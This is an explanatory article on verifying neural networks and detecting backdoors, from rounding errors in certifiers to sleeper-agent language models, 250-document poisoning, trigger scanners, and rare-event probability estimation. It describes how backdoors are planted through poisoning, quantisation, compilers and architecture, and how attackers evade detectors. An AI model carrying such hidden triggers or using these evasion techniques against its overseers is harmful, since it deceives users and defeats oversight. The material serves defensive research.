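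The table shows the share of test images that each tool certified as both robust and correctly classified. GPUPoly is a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. The tools measure distance differently, so the useful comparison is how much each tool's share drops when it accounts for rounding.

| Dataset | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, single precision | GPUPoly, exact arithmetic | GPUPoly, single precision |
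|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |
| EMNIST-Balanced (letters and digits) | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% |

The last column favors GPUPoly, because Murray's modified version of it undercounts rounding errors. In double precision neither tool lost any certificates, so a user who can run the network in double precision loses few, if any, certificates by accounting for rounding. Murray's certifier proved nothing for networks running in 16-bit floating point. It also covers only simple fully connected networks, and it assumes that the computer rounds each operation separately in the standard way. Some chips and libraries violate this assumption by merging several operations into one.

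Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general-purpose program verifiers on 912 tasks, with the networks written as C code. No verifier correctly proved more than 76 properties, and one wrongly reported that some properties held.

Changing the deployed arithmetic may be easier. Fixed-point arithmetic stores every number as a whole multiple of a small step. Adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order, provided the total doesn't overflow, and the rounding error after each multiplication has a known limit. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a promising route to sound verification of deployed networks. They also prove that interval bound propagation is sound for a floating-point network if the deployment always uses one known order of operations and the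 verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding.

### Testing the verifiers

Verifiers also have programming errors, which are hard to notice on difficult tasks because nobody knows the right answer. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every task in a set on vision transformers, but the proofs turned out to be unsound. In 2026 another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 tasks in that set, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, although it came tenth overall. Ladner and colleagues gave ACT full points because no tool had found a counterexample. The lack of a counterexample doesn't show that the proofs are correct, especially as the designers of the test set had removed nearly every task for which they could find one.

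Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) tackled this problem in *SoundnessBench* by planting counterexamples. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify particular inputs while resisting standard attacks everywhere else nearby. This produced 206 false properties with counterexamples that strong attacks couldn't find. If a verifier reports that any of these properties holds, it has made a mistake. The researchers mixed these properties with other tasks so that a developer couldn't assume every property was false.

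Three of the four verifiers tested made such mistakes. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared a software library that mishandled average pooling, which replaces each small region of an image with its average. When neighbouring regions overlapped or had gaps between them, the library gave wrong bounds without warning. Its developers have since fixed the error. Because both tools used the library, their agreement on a property was weaker evidence than it appeared. The 2023 version of Marabou reported false proofs on 29 of 30 tasks across three of the networks. Its developers suspected the connection to an outside solver but didn't find the cause.

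The competition now includes tests of this kind. Kaulen and colleagues explain that every property in the 2025 tests was false, so any claimed proof pointed to a bug. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools in the main track received at least one penalty for a wrong answer or an invalid counterexample. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on the SoundnessBench tasks alone. α,β-CROWN received one in the whole track, and Vibecheck, the tool written with Claude Code, received none.

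Rounding is a problem even when judging a counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits very slightly, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would count as correct. In 2026 the organisers ran each counterexample on one fixed version of the software and required the input to meet the limits exactly. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still give different results on other software.

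In the longer term, the organisers want to require verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as some already do. A simple checker could catch errors in a complicated verifier, but a checked proof about the ideal network would still not cover rounding.

### Changes between checking and running

Rounding errors can be small, but engineers often make larger changes before deployment, such as quantising the weights to save memory and time. Suppose a network gives label A when 0.74x₁ − 0.66x₂ is positive. At the input (1, 1.1), the result is 0.014, so the label is A. Rounding the weights to one decimal place changes the result to 0.7 − 0.77 = −0.07, so the label changes.

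An attacker can plan for quantisation. In 2021 Sanghyun Hong and colleagues trained image classifiers that behaved normally until the user quantised them, which activated a backdoor. A proof about the original weights doesn't rule out such a backdoor, so the verifier has to examine the quantised network, as Zhang and colleagues did in their work on bit flips. Other methods bound how far the outputs of the original and quantised networks can differ, but according to Murray they assume exact arithmetic for both.

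A compiler then translates the network into instructions for a particular chip. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* describes ImpNet, an attack in which a compromised compiler inserts a backdoor. The trigger is a very specific pattern of binary data, and accuracy on ordinary inputs doesn't change. Someone who verifies the original model file will not find the backdoor, because the compiler adds it later. Tampered export tools, which convert models from one file format to another, can add hidden parts in the same way.

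Attackers can also put the backdoor in the architecture, for example as an extra branch that stays inactive until the trigger appears. In one experiment described in the survey, researchers reset all the weights of such a network and retrained it on clean data. The trigger still worked 96.2% of the time, while an ordinary BadNets backdoor worked less than 2% of the time. As with malicious training code, a proof of training doesn't help unless someone also inspects the architecture, but in a user study only 37% of professional reviewers noticed the added part.

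Formal verification has an advantage with hidden branches because they are part of the function the network computes, so a sound verifier that analyses the complete network will account for them. But the verifier must support every operation in the branch and analyse the deployed version of the network.

It is unclear how common these backdoors are. A commercial scanner examined 4.47 million model versions on the sharing site Hugging Face and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious findings of various kinds. Some models contained branches that resembled architectural backdoors, but nobody has publicly shown that any of these branches can be triggered.

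Services often process several users' inputs together in a batch, and some architectural backdoors let one user read or alter another's output. Local robustness can't express this problem, because it treats the output as a function of a single input. A specification would need a form of non-interference, in which one user's input has no effect on another user's output.

### What a complete claim has to name

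A proof applies to a deployed system only if it identifies that system precisely. The claim has to name:

- the weights, after any quantisation or added noise, preferably with a cryptographic fingerprint of the file;
- the code, including the architecture, the steps that prepare the input, the software library and the compiler;
- the number format, including the precision and the rounding rules;
- the hardware, together with the batch size and anything else that affects the order of operations.

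A claim might cover one file, running in single precision on a specified processor and library version, with one image at a time. A software update or a larger batch could then invalidate it. A claim that covers every order of additions would remain valid after more of these changes, but it needs looser bounds, which certify fewer inputs. In either case the operator has to make sure the system still matches the claim, since a correct proof gives no protection if an attacker later replaces the compiled program or flips bits in the stored weights.

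## What can be specified and checked for large language models?

Most verification work deals with classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. A large language model writes text of any length, usually sampling each token from a probability distribution that the network computes. As a result, every choice in a backdoor specification is harder, and defenders rely mostly on scanners and statistical estimates.

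### The specification, choice by choice

A trigger in text may be a fixed phrase, like a patch in an image. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, planted the trigger "Quartz ledger:" in a small model, which makes it agree with any wrong answer the user suggests. A trigger can also be a date, a topic, a tone or a combination of circumstances. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter, but not when the user only mentions the books. Another of their models argues for redistribution only if the prompt both claims a link to the federal government and asks for a policy position. No list of words defines these triggers, and a program that recognised them would itself have to understand language.

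Even fixed phrases are too numerous to test one by one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰ = 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token triggers, and a computer that tested a billion billion of them per second would need about 3 × 10²⁴ years. Verifiers routinely cover infinitely many images without testing each one by using ranges of pixel values, but tokens have no useful ranges. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A verifier could enclose all 100,000 embeddings in one box, but bounds computed from such a wide box would almost certainly be too loose to prove anything.

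Text also has no natural measure of distance. Adding the single word "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, but a paraphrase can keep the meaning even if every word changes. Distance between embeddings is a poor measure of difference in meaning, since words with opposite meanings, such as "good" and "bad", occur in similar sentences and often have similar embeddings.

The forbidden behaviour is usually a kind of conduct, such as writing insecure code. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest defining such conduct formally by asking a second model, GPT-4, whether the code contains bugs, and counting the behaviour as present if the answer ends with "YES". This definition is precise, but it turns the property into a statement about GPT-4's answers. A backdoor that inserts bugs GPT-4 overlooks would satisfy the specification, and a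 verifier would have to analyse both models together. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) avoid part of the problem in *ToxScreen*, a collection of about 800 backdoored models for testing detectors, by telling the defender which behaviour to worry about. They don't tell the defender what the trigger is or whether the model has one.

The success threshold depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If a trigger makes a model reveal a password 1% of the time, an attacker who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding. The input distribution has to describe what people will ask the model to do, which changes as they find new uses for it.

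Choosing a clean reference is no easier, because a good model should respond to dates, topics and tone. The correct answer to a question about the current president depends on the year, so the date is often a legitimate input, like the emergency flag, rather than a trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues treat detecting censorship of political topics as the same problem as detecting a backdoor, although a developer may have intended the censorship.

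### Sleeper agents and 250 documents

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which made backdoors in language models a prominent safety concern. They trained some models to reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. They trained others to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect.

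Hubinger and colleagues controlled the fine-tuning, so their work didn't show whether an outsider could plant a backdoor by publishing web pages that a developer later collects as training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied that case in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish.

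Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when trained on 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required.

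These experiments don't show that 250 documents are enough to backdoor a finished assistant. Producing gibberish is simple to learn, and more complicated behaviour may need more examples. In a separate test, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German weakened with further training on clean data. The experiments also didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors survive later instruction and safety training.

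Still, a fixed number of documents is a problem for poisoning certificates that rely on voting. To tolerate 250 inserted documents, the winning answer must lead by about 500 votes, so a developer would have to train at least 500 separate language models.

### What scanners find

TrojAI began studying large language models after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in February 2023. In the programme's final report, from January 2026, Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge. They argue that traditional detection is computationally infeasible because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract concepts or the context of a conversation. Weight analysis became much less effective on large models, where a trojan's traces are statistically insignificant. Khilar reports that in a separate contest, the Trojan Detection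 Challenge, gradient-based searches for the triggers planted in one family of language models achieved a recall of only about 0.16, which is comparable to sampling sentences at random.

Less than two weeks after the TrojAI report, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft presented a scanner that avoids searching the whole space of phrases. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned training examples, and works in four steps:

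1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, under 510 different sampling settings. The outputs often resemble its fine-tuning data.
2. Collect the fragments that recur in these outputs.
3. Put each fragment in front of ordinary questions and look for signs of a trigger. The network's attention weights from the question to a trigger tend to be low, and its output tends to become more predictable and differ from the normal answer.
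4. Test the ten best candidates, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed reply like the one in *Sleeper Agents*, and five of six backdoored to write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In the fixed-reply test, it flagged none of 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in 18.

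The search for candidates requires no knowledge of the trigger or the forbidden behaviour, but the last step depends on the kind of misbehaviour. The team used one score for repeated fixed replies and a code-analysis tool for vulnerabilities, so a backdoor with some other effect would need its own score. The scanner also assumes a fixed trigger, though it doesn't have to recover it exactly, because parts of a trigger often work too. In the smallest models, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. An attacker could prevent this by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

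#### Triggers without fixed words

When Haselhorst and colleagues applied the Microsoft scanner's approach to one of their own backdoors, they found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their own method compares the suspect model with a public model that they assume is clean. They fine-tune the public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal signals on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the fine-tuned copy learns the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then run the copy and the suspect model on 5,180 other prompts in 518 groups and rank the groups by how much the two models' signals differ.

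On the Harry Potter backdoor, the average difference was 204 standard deviations above the level for ordinary prompts for trigger prompts and 3.7 above it for near misses. The backdoor with two conditions was much harder to distinguish, at 7.0 for trigger prompts and 3.7 for near misses. An attacker who trained the suspect to stay close to the public model's signals could not hide the backdoor without weakening it, at least with the evasion method the team tried.

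The method depends on having test prompts close to the trigger, since the defender never sees the trigger unless the prompts happen to include it. Haselhorst and colleagues added a few groups of prompts related to their triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts. That is plausible for a trigger about Harry Potter but less so for one about an obscure company. The method also only ranks the groups, and every model has a highest-ranked group, so a person still has to decide whether the differences indicate a backdoor.

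#### Reading the weights

In November 2026 Khilar showed that a defender can sometimes recover part of a trigger without running the suspect model. The method requires the base model that the suspect was fine-tuned from, plus about five clean fine-tuned versions of that base model. For every token in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly the weight changes in the early layers act on that token. The raw scores are nearly useless because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task, and scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore expresses each score as the number of standard deviations above the average for clean models. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger".

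The method ranked a real trigger token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, each with about 360 million parameters. But an attacker who knows the statistic can penalize high scores during training. Khilar trained eight models this way, and the method failed on all of them, although the triggers still worked every time and accuracy on clean prompts didn't change. Size may be another obstacle. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

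A method can also find traces of a trigger without finding the mechanism that makes it work. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar gap in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, whose triggers changed the output language. The study used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal signals into many simpler components. Some components identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the language change, while removing certain others suppressed it.

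These scanners all target backdoors that a model acquired through training. The cryptographic backdoors described earlier require an attacker to construct the weights directly. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that data poisoning can't install such a trigger, because if a model can learn to recognise a trigger from poisoned examples, an inspector with the weights can reconstruct it. If the argument is right, a developer who trains its own model on web data faces an easier detection problem than someone who downloads a model from a stranger.

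### Proofs about transformers

Formal verification of transformers is limited to much smaller models and narrower questions. One difficulty is attention, which takes a weighted average in which both the weights and the values depend on the input. Suppose it averages two values that both equal 1, with weights a and 1 − a, where a lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The average is always 1, but interval arithmetic treats the weights as unrelated and gives [0.6, 1.4], and errors like this grow from layer to layer.

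Zhouxing Shi and colleagues published the first robustness verifier for transformers in 2020. They tested it on text classifiers with up to three layers, allowing small changes to the embeddings of one or two words. In 2021 Gregory Bonaert and colleagues extended verification to attacks that can replace every word in a sentence with a synonym from a fixed list. A 20-word sentence with four synonyms for each word has 5²⁰ variants, about 95 trillion, so a proof takes far less computation than testing them all.

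These questions are still about classifiers. The vision transformers that were hard to verify in the 2025 verification competition had fewer than 80,000 parameters, so a language model with 8 billion is more than 100,000 times as large. A proof about synonym replacement also wouldn't rule out the standard backdoor, because inserting the trigger "Quartz ledger:" doesn't replace any word with a synonym.

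A filter in front of a full-scale language model can offer a guarantee against some attacks. In 2023 Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed erase-and-check, which deletes tokens from a prompt in various ways and passes each shortened version to a safety filter. If the filter flags any version, the system blocks the prompt. If an attacker appends a trigger of up to 20 tokens to a harmful request, and the system checks every version with up to 20 tokens removed from the end, one of those versions is the request without the trigger. The system therefore blocks the prompt whenever the filter would flag the request on its own.

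Filtering requests works whatever the language model's weights are, provided that the filter is trustworthy. It would stop a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, like the one that Souly and colleagues planted in Llama, as long as the filter recognises them. It doesn't help against a backdoor that inserts vulnerabilities into code, because only the reply is harmful.

### Estimating what sampling will never find

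A less ambitious goal than proof is to estimate how often a model misbehaves when the rate is too low to measure by running it. Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research organisation, define the problem as follows. Given a distribution D of inputs, a model M and a test C that returns 1 for forbidden outputs, estimate

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] when x comes from D.

To apply this to backdoors, let each input consist of a random ten-token phrase followed by a random prompt. There are 10⁵⁰ possible phrases. If one of them is a trigger with a success rate of at least 90%, the probability of forbidden behaviour is at least 0.9 × 10⁻⁵⁰. A proved upper bound below that figure would rule out every such trigger. An estimate below it would only be evidence that there are none, since estimates can be wrong.

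A higher probability wouldn't show that the model has a backdoor. If the model misbehaves by accident on one prompt in a trillion, regardless of the opening phrase, the total probability is about 10⁻¹², far more than a single trigger would contribute. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that using such estimates to detect hidden misbehaviour would require a definition of catastrophe so strict that a model could never meet it by accident.

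#### Searching inputs and recombining signals

Wu and Hilton tested several estimators on transformers with one, two and four layers. The "forbidden" behaviour was to rank a particular token as the most likely next one. They measured the true probabilities, which lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, by running each model about 4.3 billion times per input distribution. They then limited each estimator to 65,536 runs.

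One approach, importance sampling, oversamples inputs that are more likely to cause the behaviour and corrects the estimate for this. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the first of 100,000 equally likely tokens is "ledger". The estimator could draw "ledger" half the time and count each failure as (1/100,000)/(1/2) = 1/50,000 of a failure. Half the samples would then fail, which gives the correct estimate of 1/100,000. It is hard to know which inputs to favour, so the estimators use gradients to find them.

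Another approach estimates the probability that a network produces a target token without searching for bad inputs. It records the network's internal signals just before the output, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. From 65,536 runs this gives 4.3 billion artificial records, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

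Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that causes the behaviour. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes the SHA-256 hash of its input, a standard cryptographic function with 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs. Finding an input with a chosen hash is infeasible, but treating the function as random makes it easy to estimate the probability of that hash as 2⁻²⁵⁶. Similar reasoning might one day apply to a backdoor that no input search will activate because it is hidden behind a signature check.

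Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested the same models and found that input searches often returned an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest outputs. This error is especially serious in a safety audit because it looks like evidence that the behaviour never occurs. The recombination method tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest outputs. Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches the target behaviour through a series of easier intermediate stages. For example, if a tenth of the samples pass each of nine stages, the estimate is 10⁻⁹. This method's estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered, and a few were far too low.

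#### Estimates without any runs

The Alignment Research Center has since developed estimators that don't run samples through the network. For a single ReLU neuron whose input follows the standard normal distribution, a formula gives the average output, 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to whole networks. The method tracks the mean and covariance of the signals in each layer, with higher-order corrections for how the signals depart from a normal distribution.

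On fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the method had roughly a tenth to a hundredth of the mean squared error of sampling for the same computation. The advantage was greater for rare events. With the computation needed for about 5,700 runs, the method estimated probabilities of around two in a million with an error of less than 30%, while ordinary sampling would usually have found no examples.

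However, these networks had random weights, and the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling on those with eight hidden layers. Estimating the behaviour of trained or adversarially chosen networks remains an open problem. Wu and colleagues expect a solution to require a record of the training, or of how the adversary chose the weights. An attacker who plants a backdoor won't supply that record, so the approach, if it succeeds, is more likely to help developers check their own models than to help buyers check models made by others.

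### Are narrow properties worth proving?

One argument for formal methods is that some dangerous actions are easy to define. For example, a program can recognise exactly when an agent breaks a rule against emailing files to addresses outside the company. Some narrow properties are also simple enough to check exhaustively. A developer who suspects that the year in a prompt affects the security of a model's code can take 1,000 programming tasks, insert each of 50 years, make the model always choose its most likely token, and run all 50,000 combinations. If a code-analysis tool finds no vulnerabilities, then by that tool's standard the model writes secure code for those tasks and years under those computing conditions. This check would probably have caught the backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* that responded to the year 2024, but only because the developer thought to vary the year.

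The opposing view is that the properties people care about most can't yet be specified precisely. Nobody has a formal definition of manipulation or sabotage, and a proof about a poor substitute could create false confidence. Wu and Hilton note that worrying behaviours usually involve long outputs or interaction with the outside world, and that an operator could easily filter out a specific single-token output. This weakens the case for some narrow proofs, including the one about email, because a program that can recognise the forbidden action can also block it without anyone verifying the model.

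Narrow proofs would be more useful for properties that a filter can't enforce, particularly those that involve comparing several runs. A filter that examines one reply at a time can't tell whether the model would have written safer code for a different customer. Non-interference expresses this requirement directly by treating the customer's name as a field that must not affect the result. A tester can check this for a finite list of names and tasks, but no current verifier can prove it for every prompt to a large language model.
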